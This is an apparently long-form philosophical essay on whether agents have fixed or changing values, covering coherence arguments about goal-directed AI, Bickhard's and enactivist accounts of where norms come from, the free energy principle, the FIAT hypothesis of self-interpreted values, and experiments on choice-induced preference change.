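Stigler and Becker recommended assuming that tastes are stable because the assumption is useful, and did not claim to have proved it. They complained that changing tastes give a theorist "endless degrees of freedom", since one can always invent a new taste to explain a new action. But fixed values give the theorist just as much freedom if nothing limits what they may be about.

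Take any agent and list what it does in every situation it could face. Then define a utility function over whole histories h, which are complete sequences of events:

u(h) = 1 if the agent does what is on the list at every point in h

u(h) = 0 otherwise

An agent that follows the list is certain to score 1, and departing from the list could only lower its expected score. It therefore maximises expected utility, with a utility function that never changes. We assumed nothing about the list, so the construction works for any behaviour. For a woman who loses her faith at forty, the function assigns 1 to a life with prayer up to forty and none afterwards, so on this description she had the same values at twenty and at sixty.

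AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its utility function could return 1 if it does whatever it in fact does. The essay responds to Rohin Shah, who used this construction against the argument that a capable AI system would satisfy axioms like von Neumann and Morgenstern's and would therefore pursue goals. Shah answered that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal. Richard Ngo concluded in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that Shah was broadly correct, though Ngo later lost confidence in his own definitions. A critical reply, *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, grants that Shah's argument is technically sound and objects only that he missed a connection between the axioms and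 goals.

People care about histories, which is a reason not to block the construction by forbidding utility functions over them. AI Impacts points out that an airline could claim to have exploited its passengers as a trader exploits someone with circular preferences. A woman who buys a round trip comes home poorer but doesn't regret it because she wanted the journey.

But we can write down the constructed function only after we know what the agent does. When the believer is thirty-nine, one function gives 1 to a life in which she prays until she dies, and another gives 1 to a life in which she stops next year. Both fit everything she has done so far. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about any record of behaviour, since an agent could always have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

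Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, reach a similar result with an even simpler utility function, which gives every outcome the same score. Every action is then as good as any other, so anything counts as a rational agent. They note that this description makes no false predictions, but no informative ones either. They therefore reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for things whose behaviour also varies with their circumstances. This excludes a stone but not a creature that twitches faster in some surroundings than in others, because every twitch is still optimal when all outcomes score the same. To say something informative about the creature, we have to restrict the utility function.

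### Restrictions that make the claim testable

One option is to let the function score only states of the world, meaning snapshots of how things are at one time. A forum post, *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, considers the claim that a single fixed utility function over such states describes a system's decisions well. The post suggests that this claim predicts people and other animals badly, but labels itself low-confidence speculation. The restriction also has to exclude a fair amount of detail to make a difference. A snapshot that includes every memory and footprint records most of the past, so a function over very detailed states can do nearly everything that a function over histories can. If we leave such details out, circular trading becomes irrational again, but so does the round trip, unless her memories of it count as part of the state.

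Theorists can also keep histories and limit the function in other ways. They can commit to it before they see the behaviour it has to explain, or require it to be much simpler than a list of the agent's actions. "She likes seeing new places" passes both tests if we can use it to predict which tickets the traveller will buy next year.

Economists have worked out what a fixed preference implies for someone who always buys the best combination of goods she can afford. If the price of tea rises and she receives just enough money to leave her as well off as before, she will not buy more tea. With the same kind of compensation, a small rise in the price of tea changes her purchases of coffee by as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee changes her purchases of tea. If her purchases break either rule, she either lacked a single fixed preference over those goods or did not always act on it.

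Passing the test proves less than failing it. Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, describes a consumer who can process only a limited amount of information, and who therefore chooses each affordable bundle x with a probability proportional to

p₀(x) × exp(βU(x))

Here p₀ gives the consumer's habits, U the value of the bundle, and β the capacity to process information. When β is zero the consumer acts from habit alone, and as β grows the consumer becomes almost certain to choose the best bundle. Bhandari derives both rules for this consumer's average purchases, provided the budget limits what the consumer buys. The rules follow from the exponential formula and still hold if an arbitrary function replaces U, so consumers can obey them without being perfect textbook maximisers. The replacement function must still stay the same while prices vary, so the result is more informative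 about rationality than about stability. Consumers who obey the rules one year could still have different tastes the next.

Theories of changing preferences also differ in how much they allow to change. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley 2008) compares three models. In the first, an agent's preferences change only because she gets new information. The second also lets her prior beliefs change, and the third, the most general, lets her fundamental desires change too. A defender of fixed values is easiest to refute when relying on the first model, since we can often find out what someone has learned. We seldom have separate evidence of a person's prior beliefs, so it is much easier to invent a change in them that would explain her new preferences.

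Dietrich and List raise a different difficulty for explaining every change as learning. Such explanations keep tastes simple, but they require the agent to have beliefs and preferences about a far more finely divided set of outcomes than people plausibly have in mind.

### The child who hates violence

Ammann's argument from open-endedness already makes it unlikely that every adult value was latent in the child. She adds a case that involves no unfamiliar concepts. A child who finds every form of violence atrocious may grow up to be a pacifist who rejects all use of force, or she may come to support a strong state because she thinks its monopoly on force reduces violence overall. The child's early feelings seem to fit both outcomes equally well.

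A believer in latent values can answer that one of the two positions was in the child from the start and we couldn't tell which. Ammann objects that this adds something unobservable to our picture of the child without helping us predict anything. If the outcome instead depends on what happens to the child and which ideas she meets, her values could have developed differently, and by Ammann's definition they will have changed.

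The objection about prediction is an argument from simplicity, and evidence could overturn it. If children with the same early temperament became pacifists whether they grew up among soldiers or Quakers, it would be reasonable to think that something in them had determined this early. Without such evidence, assuming a latent value doesn't improve our predictions.

Someone who believes in fixed *fundamental* values has an easier answer. On this view, the child wants less violence and will still want it as an adult. The pacifist and the supporter of a strong state share that value but disagree about how to achieve it. This case resembles the yellow box, and Ammann's description of it gives no reason to reject the comparison.

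The case is stronger if the two adults whom the child might become agree about the facts. Suppose both are certain that one shot from a police officer will prevent two murders, with no other effects. The pacifist still objects to the shot because she thinks people should not commit violence, while the other approves of it because she thinks there should be as little violence as possible. The eight-year-old hated violence without ever having to choose between these values, just as the rescuer had never needed to ask whether she valued one man's survival or the number of survivors.

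### Ever deeper values

The defender can still look for a deeper value that the pacifist and the supporter of the state share. Ammann replies that "fundamental" has two meanings. It may mean only that a value is hard to change, as the wish not to go hungry is harder to change than a liking for a particular food. Developmental accounts allow for such values. They conflict only with the stronger claim that fundamental values never change and that every change in other values serves them.

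She objects to the stronger claim because a theorist can always appeal to a deeper value when one seems to change. The man values the box for the chocolates, the chocolates because he likes tasty food, and tasty food for the sake of pleasure. If he stops liking chocolate, we can say that he still values tasty food. She thinks this approach explains nothing because it can accommodate any change. We may be sure that Garry seeks pleasure and still have no idea whether he will come to like jazz.

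Her charge is plainly right about the utility function over histories, and about pleasure if "pleasure" means whatever Garry ends up choosing. It is much weaker against Stigler and Becker, who say what must rise and fall with experience and so could turn out to be wrong. It would also fail against a theory in which pleasure was measured separately, perhaps by asking Garry how he felt while reading. If he kept choosing poems that bored him when more enjoyable books were available, that would be evidence against the theory.

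A commenter on Ammann's essays defends fixed values in another way, arguing that our terminal values are the ones we don't want to change or lose. We do want our opinions about how to organise society to change, so the commenter doesn't count them as terminal. Our terminal value on that subject, in the commenter's view, is a meta-value about how such opinions should change.

The commenter claims that we should work out what our terminal values are and protect them. Ammann's observations about children do not refute this, because the commenter admits that real people are not coherent enough to have immutable terminal values. People's values drift, and they confuse what they want for its own sake with what they want as a means. But because the claim is about what people should do, it does not support the fixed-value model as a description of anyone.

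The commenter's definition also departs from the usual one. A man may love his garden for its own sake and not mind the thought that he will care about something else in old age. A believer may want above all to keep her faith and lose it anyway. And a fixed meta-value can leave most of the change in a person's values unexplained. Suppose the child's meta-value is that her politics should follow the best arguments. This is compatible with both pacifism and support for a strong state until we know which arguments she will find good, and we still need to explain how she came to hold one of them.

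### What Harriet can tell Garry

Ammann's remaining objection concerns the words people use to think about their values. If Garry's friend Harriet, who loves poetry, can explain what she finds marvellous in it, he gets some idea of what he is missing and a reason to keep trying. But he learns almost nothing about what to look for if she calls poetry an effective strategy for seeking pleasure.

Ammann takes this thought from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. In *Value in Ethics and Economics*, Anderson says it makes no sense to reason about what is good without thick evaluative concepts, such as "tender" and "cruel", which both describe a thing and judge it. She argues that people who try to do without these concepts become unable to appreciate many real values. They also stop developing finer distinctions and the new ways of caring about things that come with them.

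Anderson argued that there are many kinds of value, against theorists who reduce them all to one. Her argument therefore counts against the view that pleasure is the single fixed value, but not against the view that people have many fixed values, including tenderness and courage. Her argument is also about how to deliberate, so a desire for pleasure could still cause all Garry's efforts, even if he reads better when he isn't thinking about pleasure.

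Stigler and Becker could even explain why Harriet's richer conversation helps, since it trains Garry and so raises his S. But their model treats appreciation as a single quantity, and two readers with equally good training may come to love different poets. A higher S makes poetry easier to enjoy without favouring either poet. Stigler and Becker said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

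## Where an agent's first values come from

Explanations of a new value usually begin with an older one. Perhaps Garry came to poetry through a liking for songs, and to songs through the pleasure he took as a baby in his mother's voice. Such a series can't go back forever. If some values didn't grow out of earlier ones, a developmental account has to explain how something that valued nothing came to have values.

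Evolution partly explains where an agent's first values come from, since babies who didn't like milk left few descendants. But selection explains only why creatures that like milk are common, not why milk can be good for a baby when nothing is good or bad for a pebble. Selection alone can't account for that difference, because the pebbles on a riverbed also have the shapes that lasted. One family of theories attributes it to the fact that a baby, unlike a pebble, has to keep itself going.

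### From a candle flame to a bacterium

Mark Bickhard's *Developmental Normativity and Normative Development* begins with two ways a thing can last. An atom lasts because breaking it up would take energy, so if nothing disturbs it, it can stay the same for billions of years. A candle flame lasts only while fuel and oxygen flow in and waste flows out, and it goes out if sealed in a jar. The flame helps keep itself supplied. Its heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick and turns to vapour, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. Bickhard calls such a process self-maintaining.

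The flame can't do anything when the wax runs low, but a bacterium in a sugar solution can adjust to changes around it. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises, and tumbles into a new direction if the concentration falls. Swimming helps the bacterium stay alive only when it leads towards food, and the bacterium switches between swimming and tumbling accordingly. It is "recursively" self-maintaining, meaning that it goes on maintaining itself as its circumstances change.

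Bickhard finds two primitive norms here. First, swimming is functional when it helps the bacterium survive and dysfunctional when it doesn't. Second, the bacterium can be mistaken. By swimming, it in effect presupposes that swimming will help under present conditions, which is false in a saccharin solution because saccharin won't feed it. The bacterium doesn't know about sugar or saccharin, but its chemistry determines which conditions would make the presupposition true.

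David Hume doubted that anyone could get from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. Bickhard thinks the argument people build on this remark falsely assumes that every new term abbreviates a phrase in terms we already have. If that were so, we could replace "ought" with its definition, then replace the terms in that definition with theirs, until only factual terms remained. But mathematicians also define terms implicitly. David Hilbert's axioms for geometry fix what can count as a point or a line by the relations between them, without translating either word into an earlier vocabulary.

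This removes one argument that norms cannot emerge from facts, but Bickhard accepts that he must still show how they do. The example of the bacterium may show only that it needs sugar if it is to survive. A flame likewise needs oxygen to keep burning, but nobody thinks a draught matters to the flame. The bacterium differs because what it needs to survive helps to explain what it does next. That is enough for a simple form of guidance, though perhaps not for caring.

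### How further norms emerge

At any moment, a frog may have several things it could do, such as catching either of two flies, catching a worm, or escaping the shadow of a hawk. It needs some way to register these possibilities and select among them. For Bickhard, registering possibilities develops into representation, and selecting among them develops into motivation. He thinks a theory of motivation has to explain what an animal does next, not why it does anything at all, because living things are always active and would die if they stopped.

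Learning changes which actions an animal selects. Ways of acting that succeed tend to persist, while those that fail become unstable, so the animal varies them next time. An animal that keeps hearing a plain tone learns to cancel it out. If the tone ends in an electric shock, the animal can't do this, and it learns instead to jump off the grid that delivers the shock. A signal of low blood sugar likewise continues until the animal eats. Bickhard explains all three results by the same process, in which the nervous system settles on whatever lets it anticipate the course of events.

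He derives curiosity from this as well. When nothing is urgent, the animal picks activities that it expects to go well. Unfamiliar situations leave it unsure how to proceed, but it can learn that some kinds of uncertainty end in success, and it will then look for more of them. A toddler soon gets bored of grass. If she becomes a botanist, grass interests her again because she can now find new questions in it and expects to answer them. So neither curiosity nor the enjoyment of music or mathematics needs its own innate module.

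Bickhard keeps the word "value" for goals that concern the agent's own ways of acting, and he explains them using levels of the mind. The first level deals with the world, and the second deals with the first in the same way. A strategy of trying three times before giving up involves the number three without representing it, but the second level can represent it. Similarly, a child may be persistent before she has any idea of persistence, and then make it a goal once she can reflect on her habits. The new value "unfolds" from what was implicit in her behaviour. It can also expose conflicts that she hadn't noticed, as when a boy finds that being the toughest child in the playground is hard to combine with being liked.

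Bickhard's account resembles the idea of latent values, which Ammann rejects, except that the same behaviour may permit several values to unfold. The persistent child could come to value effort, winning or never asking for help. By Ammann's test, her values have changed because they could have developed differently.

### What it takes to be an agent

The enactive approach to the mind, which treats thought as growing out of an organism's active dealings with its surroundings, also begins with self-maintenance. Its founders described autopoiesis, the process by which a living cell keeps producing its own parts and membrane. A cell is either producing itself or dead, so it is hard to see from autopoiesis alone how anything could be bad for a cell that survives it. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore adds adaptivity, an organism's capacity to regulate itself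 in relation to the limits within which it can live. An adaptive cell responds as it drifts towards one of these limits, so a food shortage can count as bad for the cell long before it starves.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), build this idea into a definition of an agent, with three conditions:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, and doesn't rely on an observer to draw the boundary.
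- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
- Normativity: the system regulates that interaction by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail.

They test the conditions on five cases.

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Meets a norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
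| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits it | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column is about the interaction described. A person with Parkinson's disease is an agent, but her tremor is not something she does.

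The asymmetry condition took the most work. One might say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Statistical measures of influence don't help much either, since a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in nearly the same way once they are in the air. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the agent's state S and the environment's state E as each depending on the other, under a set of conditions Q:

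dS/dt = F(S, E) under conditions Q

dE/dt = G(S, E) under conditions Q

So far the relation is symmetrical. An agent can also change some of the conditions in Q at certain moments. The diver does this when she jumps, because she leaves solid ground and enters free fall, where gravity moves her. The bird does it by moving its wings slightly.

In their final definition, an agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its interactions with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. They don't restrict this to living things. However, a robot doesn't qualify merely because it moves around, since its designers usually decide which things are part of it and what counts as success for it.

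### The bacterium that chases the wrong sugar

These accounts identify what is good for an organism, but they may not identify what it values. In the master's thesis *Valuation*, Krude (2025) imagines a bacterium that can digest only sucrose but, because its sensors are faulty, detects only trehalose, a similar sugar that it cannot use. Wherever it starts, it moves around obstacles towards the trehalose and ignores sucrose.

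If value depends on survival, the bacterium values sucrose, and its pursuit of trehalose is a malfunction. If value depends on what the bacterium seeks and how it sorts its surroundings, it values trehalose. Krude accepts both answers by distinguishing an observer's perspective from the bacterium's own, and uses enactivism for the bacterium's perspective.

The distinction between interests and values is useful even if one doubts that a bacterium has a perspective. Anyone who smokes for pleasure values something that is bad for her. The woman who likes sweet things gets what she wants from saccharin, although it feeds neither her nor the bacterium. If values are what guide an agent's choices, self-maintenance directly explains only its interests, and something else must connect those interests to what it pursues. In most bacteria, natural selection has made this connection by eliminating those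 that pursued molecules that didn't feed them, but people can pursue things that don't serve their interests for a lifetime.

### Preferences as expected observations

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle gives a mathematical version of the link between staying in existence and having preferences. Levine presents it alongside expected utility theory. Instead of a utility function, the agent has a goal distribution g, which gives a probability to each observation x it might make. The surprise of an observation is −log g(x), so less probable observations are more surprising. The agent prefers courses of action that it expects to bring little surprise. For example, a creature whose g puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C finds being cold surprising, so it puts on a coat.

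We can translate this into utilities by setting

u(x) = log g(x)

Suppose a creature can observe only "warm" and "cold", with g(warm) = 0.9 and g(cold) = 0.1. Taking natural logarithms gives u(warm) = −0.105 and u(cold) = −2.303. Without a coat, the creature expects to be warm with probability 0.5, and its expected utility is about −1.20. With a coat, it expects to be warm with probability 0.8, which raises its expected utility to about −0.54, so it puts on the coat. An expected utility maximiser with the same u would do the same.

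We can also derive g from utilities. If warm has utility 1 and cold has utility 0, then g(warm) and g(cold) must be proportional to e¹ and e⁰, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. Multiplying both utilities by ten leaves the preferences unchanged under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but it raises g(warm) to more than 0.9999.

That difference in scale matters because the full formula contains a second term. The score of a course of action, which the agent tries to make as low as possible, is

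expected free energy = expected surprise − expected information

The information is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state of the world from its observations. Levine notes that an ordinary utility maximiser wants information only to make better choices later, whereas this agent values it directly. Its preference for information can outweigh its preference for warmth. Suppose the first creature, with its g of 0.9 and 0.1, can either sit by a fire that is certain to keep it warm or go for a walk that leaves it warm with probability 0.9. It always senses accurately which state it is in. The fire has an expected surprise of 0.105 and brings no information, so it scores 0.105. The walk has an expected surprise of 0.325 and brings 0.325 of information, so it scores 0. Lower scores are better, so the creature goes for the walk. The scale of the utilities determines how much warmth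 the creature will give up to learn something.

Critics of the principle objected that an agent avoiding surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The reply is that surprise is measured against g, which may give food and company high probability, and that a dark room provides little information. This answers the objection by putting the agent's preferences into g. But as Levine points out, any bounded utility function on observations can be written as log g plus a constant. The formula therefore fits a creature that "expects" to read poetry just as well as one that "expects" to be warm. To explain where first values come from, we need to know why g has one shape rather than another. For body temperature there is a good explanation, because people whose temperature stays far from 37°C soon die.

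### Persisting, being selected and having reasons

Ammann uses the free energy principle more cautiously. She names three pressures on agents in *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, and uses the principle to spell out the first, the pressure to persist.

She thinks three pressures affect real agents, though none does so in a pure form. She calls the first "thinghood". On her reading of the free energy principle, anything that persists as a distinct thing must already be minimising expected free energy, so its internal states must track some features of its surroundings. Her notion of a thing includes slightly more than living things. The second pressure is natural selection, which requires inherited variation and in which she includes the accidents of history. The third is rational coherence, which begins to matter once selection also happens in thought and an agent can reject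 a plan without suffering its results.

She offers this as speculation and calls some of it "poetry". Bagiński doubts that the simplest persisting things make inferences at all, and prefers to say they follow some simple procedure that happens to keep them going. Ammann defends the mathematics, but concedes that even if it is correct, it "doesn't constrain the world very much". She compares it with the theory of evolution, which is true but can't be used to predict what a particular mouse's offspring will look like.

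Her concession seems right, especially for values. A monk, a gambler and an accountant value different things, but all of them persist and keep their bodies at 37°C. Thinghood excludes only values that would quickly destroy whatever held them. Rational coherence excludes circular preferences, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow any utility function. Natural selection explains much more, such as why people like sugar and fear snakes, but it can only have favoured values that helped their ancestors reproduce in the surroundings they lived in.

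### What survival does not explain

Natural selection can explain some self-sacrifice. Children carry copies of their parents' genes, so a tendency for parents to risk their lives for their children can spread. This explanation doesn't cover a prisoner who starves himself to death for a political cause, particularly if he has no relatives who stand to gain.

Contraception is a problem for the idea that people's basic value is to reproduce. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex, which for most of human history was enough to produce children. Couples who use contraception satisfy that desire without the consequence that made it useful to their ancestors, much as saccharin provides sweetness without calories. Natural selection therefore explains why they still want sex, but their wish to have no children needs another explanation. It may come from values such as a career, or concern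 for the children they already have.

Love of poetry looks useless by either standard, but Bickhard's theory explains it better than a simple appeal to survival does. Garry at first finds poems confusing. As he learns to read them, he comes to expect that he can resolve the confusion, so he seeks out more. The theory implies that poems that are too easy will bore him and that ones he has no hope of understanding will put him off, and a psychologist could test this. It is less able to explain why he still loves a poem he has known by heart for thirty years, unless he keeps finding new difficulties in it. It would also have to explain what Garry gets from poems that he doesn't get from crosswords, which offer uncertainty he can resolve more reliably.

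If the self that has to survive can include more than the body, survival can explain any choice unless we limit what counts as the self. We could say that a hunger striker who dies preserves himself as a loyal member of his movement, but we could also say that a prisoner who gives up the strike preserves himself. A utility function that fits any history has the same fault.

### When later norms become independent

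The better reply is that the purpose that explains an agent's first values need not explain its later ones. A norm can begin by serving survival and persist after it no longer does. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this, saying that an agent's norms may be tied only indirectly to its biological needs, or may belong to self-sustaining psychological and cultural forms of life. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from protocells, simple forerunners of living cells, to human autonomy.

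A habit shows how a pattern of behaviour could sustain itself. A woman who walks every morning stays fit enough to enjoy walking, and she gets to know people who expect to see her on the way. Whether or not the habit prolongs her life, it helps maintain the conditions it needs to continue, much as a flame does.

But a smoking habit maintains itself at least as well. If a smoker who wants to quit gets through a day without a cigarette, she weakens the habit but succeeds by her own standards. So self-maintenance can't be what makes a pattern of behaviour one of her values. The reply still needs a mechanism by which a norm comes to belong to the agent, so that she treats departures from it as her own failures. It also needs to explain how such a norm can come to override the biological needs it grew from, as it does in a hunger striker.

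Krude recognizes that if pleasure and survival are both final goals, wanted for their own sake, there is no higher goal by which to rank them, and so proposes that we judge each in light of the other. This describes the conflict fairly well but doesn't resolve it, because each goal ranks first by its own standard. Krude traces both goals to evolution and leaves it to future research to explain why people value the final goals they set themselves.

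Of these accounts, Bickhard's levels come closest to a mechanism. They explain how an agent could turn a pattern in its own behaviour into a goal, but not which pattern it will pick out. The persistent child's behaviour fits a love of effort and a love of winning equally well, and what she comes to value may depend on how she interprets that behaviour.

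## Forming values by interpreting one's own behaviour

*Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, 2022) proposes that people acquire many of their values by interpreting their own behaviour. A person in effect asks what a coherent agent would have been aiming for if it had behaved as she did, then adopts that aim and pursues it more deliberately than before. For example, a child who has worked at a jigsaw for an hour might conclude that she must care about finishing what she starts, and from then on care about it.

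Benson-Tilsen calls this the FIAT hypothesis, short for "Fictitious Imputed Adopted Telos" ("telos" is Greek for an aim). The child imputes the aim by reading it into her own behaviour. The aim may be fictitious, since she might have stayed at the table only because nobody called her away. But once she adopts it, it guides her like any other value.

### From inborn reactions to adopted goals

The process starts from inborn reactions, such as an animal's avoidance of pain. Newborn babies cry when they are hungry and look at faces more than at scrambled faces. These reactions push behaviour in certain directions, though the baby has no goal in mind. As she grows, she notices these patterns in her behaviour and takes them further than the reactions alone would. This gives her new behaviour to interpret, and she may adopt further goals based on it. She also interprets other people. When a mother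 pulls her toddler's hand away from a glass sculpture, the toddler learns that the sculpture matters and may come to treat it as precious too.

Natural selection can build a reflex, but it can't easily give an animal a concept such as death to use in its goals. People nevertheless come to fear death itself, and if they form values by interpreting their own behaviour, that would explain how. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a child who avoids pain, illness, getting lost and being alone could find a pattern in what she avoids, with death as the extreme case. Selection would then need to supply only the separate aversions and a tendency to look for the aim behind them.

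He applies the idea to fear of snakes. The psychologists LoBue and Adolph found that infants take a special interest in snakes but are not clearly afraid of them, whereas perhaps 40% of adults say they fear them. According to the FIAT hypothesis, the child notices how closely she watches snakes and concludes that they must be important to her. A natural guess is that they are important because they are dangerous, so she starts to treat them that way.

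This example is not ideal, because the child mostly acquires a belief. If she already wanted to stay alive, she would avoid snakes once she thought they were dangerous, without needing a new value. Coming to care about someone one has helped is a better example. Suppose a woman carries a neighbour's shopping upstairs because she happens to be walking behind him. Looking back, she explains this by supposing that she cares how he is. So she asks after him the next day, and later visits him when he is ill, which would be odd if she didn't care. After a year of this, she plainly values his welfare for its own sake.

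### Too many interpretations

Benson-Tilsen himself points out a large gap in the hypothesis. The same behaviour can fit many aims, and he doesn't specify how a person settles on one. He quotes a colleague's remark that "interpretation needs a criterion". A child who watches snakes closely could equally well decide that they are good to eat. Infants also watch faces closely, yet few adults conclude that faces are a threat. He asks what the hypothesis would *not* explain.

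Bayes's rule shows where the gap lies. If the child at the jigsaw were working out her own goal as an observer would, she would use

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Like Bickhard's persistent child, she might love effort, love winning or dislike asking for help. If each of these would have kept her at the table with probability 0.8, the behaviour favours none of them, and her conclusion depends entirely on P(goal), which is how plausible she found each goal beforehand. That might come from what her parents praise, or from which words for character she happens to know.

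An outside observer could wait for more evidence about the child, such as whether she asks for help with a puzzle she can't finish alone, but the child's own first guess about herself changes what she does next. If she decides that she is someone who never asks for help, she will refuse it, and her refusal will seem to confirm the guess. An accident in how she first interprets her behaviour could therefore settle what she values as an adult. This is an example of path dependence, in which an agent's final values depend on the order or accidents of its experience.

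Coherence alone can't be the criterion, because any past fits some utility function over whole histories. The person must also prefer some coherent descriptions to others, perhaps because they are simple or because they give her something to do next.

Another difficulty is that people can impute an aim to themselves without adopting it. A coherent agent who smoked twenty cigarettes a day would presumably want cigarettes, but a smoker who wants to quit doesn't adopt that aim. Benson-Tilsen can reply that the smoker's attempts to quit are behaviour too, and that a better interpretation would include them. But the hypothesis doesn't yet explain how she could decide that her attempts to quit express her aims and her smoking doesn't.

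### Caring, pretending and having cared all along

The woman who helps her neighbour might only want to look kind. Benson-Tilsen proposes to distinguish FIAT from signalling by what people do when nobody is watching. Both explanations predict that she will help while others can see her. If it snows overnight and she could clear his path without anyone finding out who did it, FIAT strongly predicts that she will still do it. Signalling predicts this only weakly. She might still clear the path because she worries that someone will see her after all, or because keeping up the habit lets her act kindly more convincingly in public.

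The test is good for telling real care from pretence, but it doesn't show where the care came from. A woman who was fond of her neighbour before she first picked up his shopping would also clear the snow. Looking back on her behaviour would reveal a value she already had, as a believer in latent values would expect. Benson-Tilsen recognises this problem when he asks how a fictitious goal differs from a real one that is tacit or that a person pursues incompetently.

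To test whether people's actions shape their values or only reflect them, an experimenter would have to get people to act in some way regardless of their existing values, and then see whether their values changed to match. Psychologists have tried to do something like this since the 1950s, mostly with small choices between consumer goods.

The closest psychological theory to FIAT is self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem proposed in 1967. We can't observe what strangers want, so we infer it from what they do. When we see someone give money to a homeless person, we conclude that he is generous. Bem argued that people whose own preferences are vague infer them in the same way. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, give the example of a shopper who can't tell whether she likes a brand of shampoo but remembers buying it before. She assumes she had a good reason,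 so she buys it again. If she has forgotten that she first bought it because it was on special offer, she wrongly concludes that she likes it.

Bem's shopper forms a belief about what she likes, and that belief could be false. FIAT adds that such a belief can become true, because a person who believes she has an aim begins to pursue it.

### Do choices change preferences or reveal them?

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the experiment that most later work has followed. Participants rate a set of objects, choose between pairs of them, and then rate them all again. Typically the rating of the chosen object goes up and that of the rejected one goes down. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives, and measure it as

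spread = change in rating of chosen object − change in rating of rejected object

People often like an item more after choosing it over another. Most psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's name for the discomfort people feel when their attitudes and actions conflict. A woman who picks a toaster over a radio has given up the radio's good points and accepted the toaster's bad ones, so she feels better if she decides that the toaster was much nicer anyway. Self-perception theory explains the same result without appealing to discomfort, since she could infer from her choice that she likes toasters.

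For half a century few people questioned whether her preferences had changed. Then Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that the spread could appear even if they hadn't. Suppose a man likes apples at 55 on a scale of 100 and pears at 45, but each rating he gives is randomly 5 points too high or too low. Sometimes he will rate both at 50, because his rating for apples was too low and his rating for pears too high. An experimenter looking for a difficult choice offers him this pair, and he takes the apples, which he liked better all along. When he rates the fruits again, his ratings will on average be 55 and 45. The experimenter records a spread of 10 points, although the man's preferences haven't changed.

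Chen and Risen introduced a control condition in which people rate everything twice and choose only afterwards. The man would show the same 10-point spread between his two ratings, but his choice couldn't have caused it because he hadn't made it yet. If choosing does have an effect, the spread should be larger in people who choose after the first rating but before the second. Lee and Holyoak (2021) report in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* that Chen and Risen found a significant spread in their control condition, but that several later studies found a significantly larger one when the choice came before the second rating.

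In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi show that the mathematical proof behind this objection, by Chen and Risen, is incorrect, though they can recover the result in a particular case. They also point out that researchers have found spreading in designs that should be free of the flaw, such as those in which people choose blind. Experiments still need to guard against cases like that of the man with the apples, because the mistake in the general proof doesn't rule them out.

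Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies that did so, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), which is conventionally between small and medium. They found no evidence that selective publication had produced it. However, *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports an experiment that required participants to compare the items directly and found no change in preferences after a choice. Even so, the pooled result makes it hard to argue that the whole effect is a statistical mistake.

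Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested whether the act of choosing is enough to change people's preferences. Many earlier experimenters had tricked participants about what they chose, for example by swapping cards. Alós-Ferrer and Granic instead ran a large, preregistered online experiment using lotteries for real money. Participants first chose between a lottery *a* and another lottery that was, at random, either obviously better or obviously worse. Nearly anyone who likes money would reject *a* for the better lottery and choose it over the worse one, so chance determined who had chosen *a*. Participants then chose between *a* and a new lottery *b*, each of which had some advantage over the other. Those who had chosen *a* the first time picked it about as often as those who had rejected it.

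This result is evidence against the idea that choosing something automatically makes people like it more, but it is weaker evidence against FIAT. A person who took *a* because the alternative plainly paid less can fully explain her choice, so she has no reason to infer that she is especially fond of *a*. If people interpret their own actions sensibly, they should form new aims only from actions they can't otherwise explain. Likewise, if the neighbour had paid the woman on the stairs to carry the bags, she would have no reason to conclude that she cares about him.

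### The change begins before the choice

If people come to like things by looking back on what they have chosen, their ratings should change after they choose. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, tested when ratings change, using 178 people and 100 snack foods. Everyone rated the snacks from 1 to 100, chose between 50 pairs and rated the snacks again. Some participants also had to rate both snacks while deciding, just before they clicked on the one they preferred. In those ratings, the gap between the snack they went on to choose and the one they rejected was already an average of 4.0 points wider than in the first ratings. In the final ratings it was only 2.1 points wider than in the first, the same as for participants who had simply clicked.

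In another group, the ratings people gave while deciding counted as their choice, and the spread reached 6.5 points before falling to 2.2. The procedure may explain part of the larger figure, because these participants had to give the snacks different scores in order to choose. The group that rated and then clicked could give equal scores, so its 4.0 points are better evidence that valuations change during deliberation.

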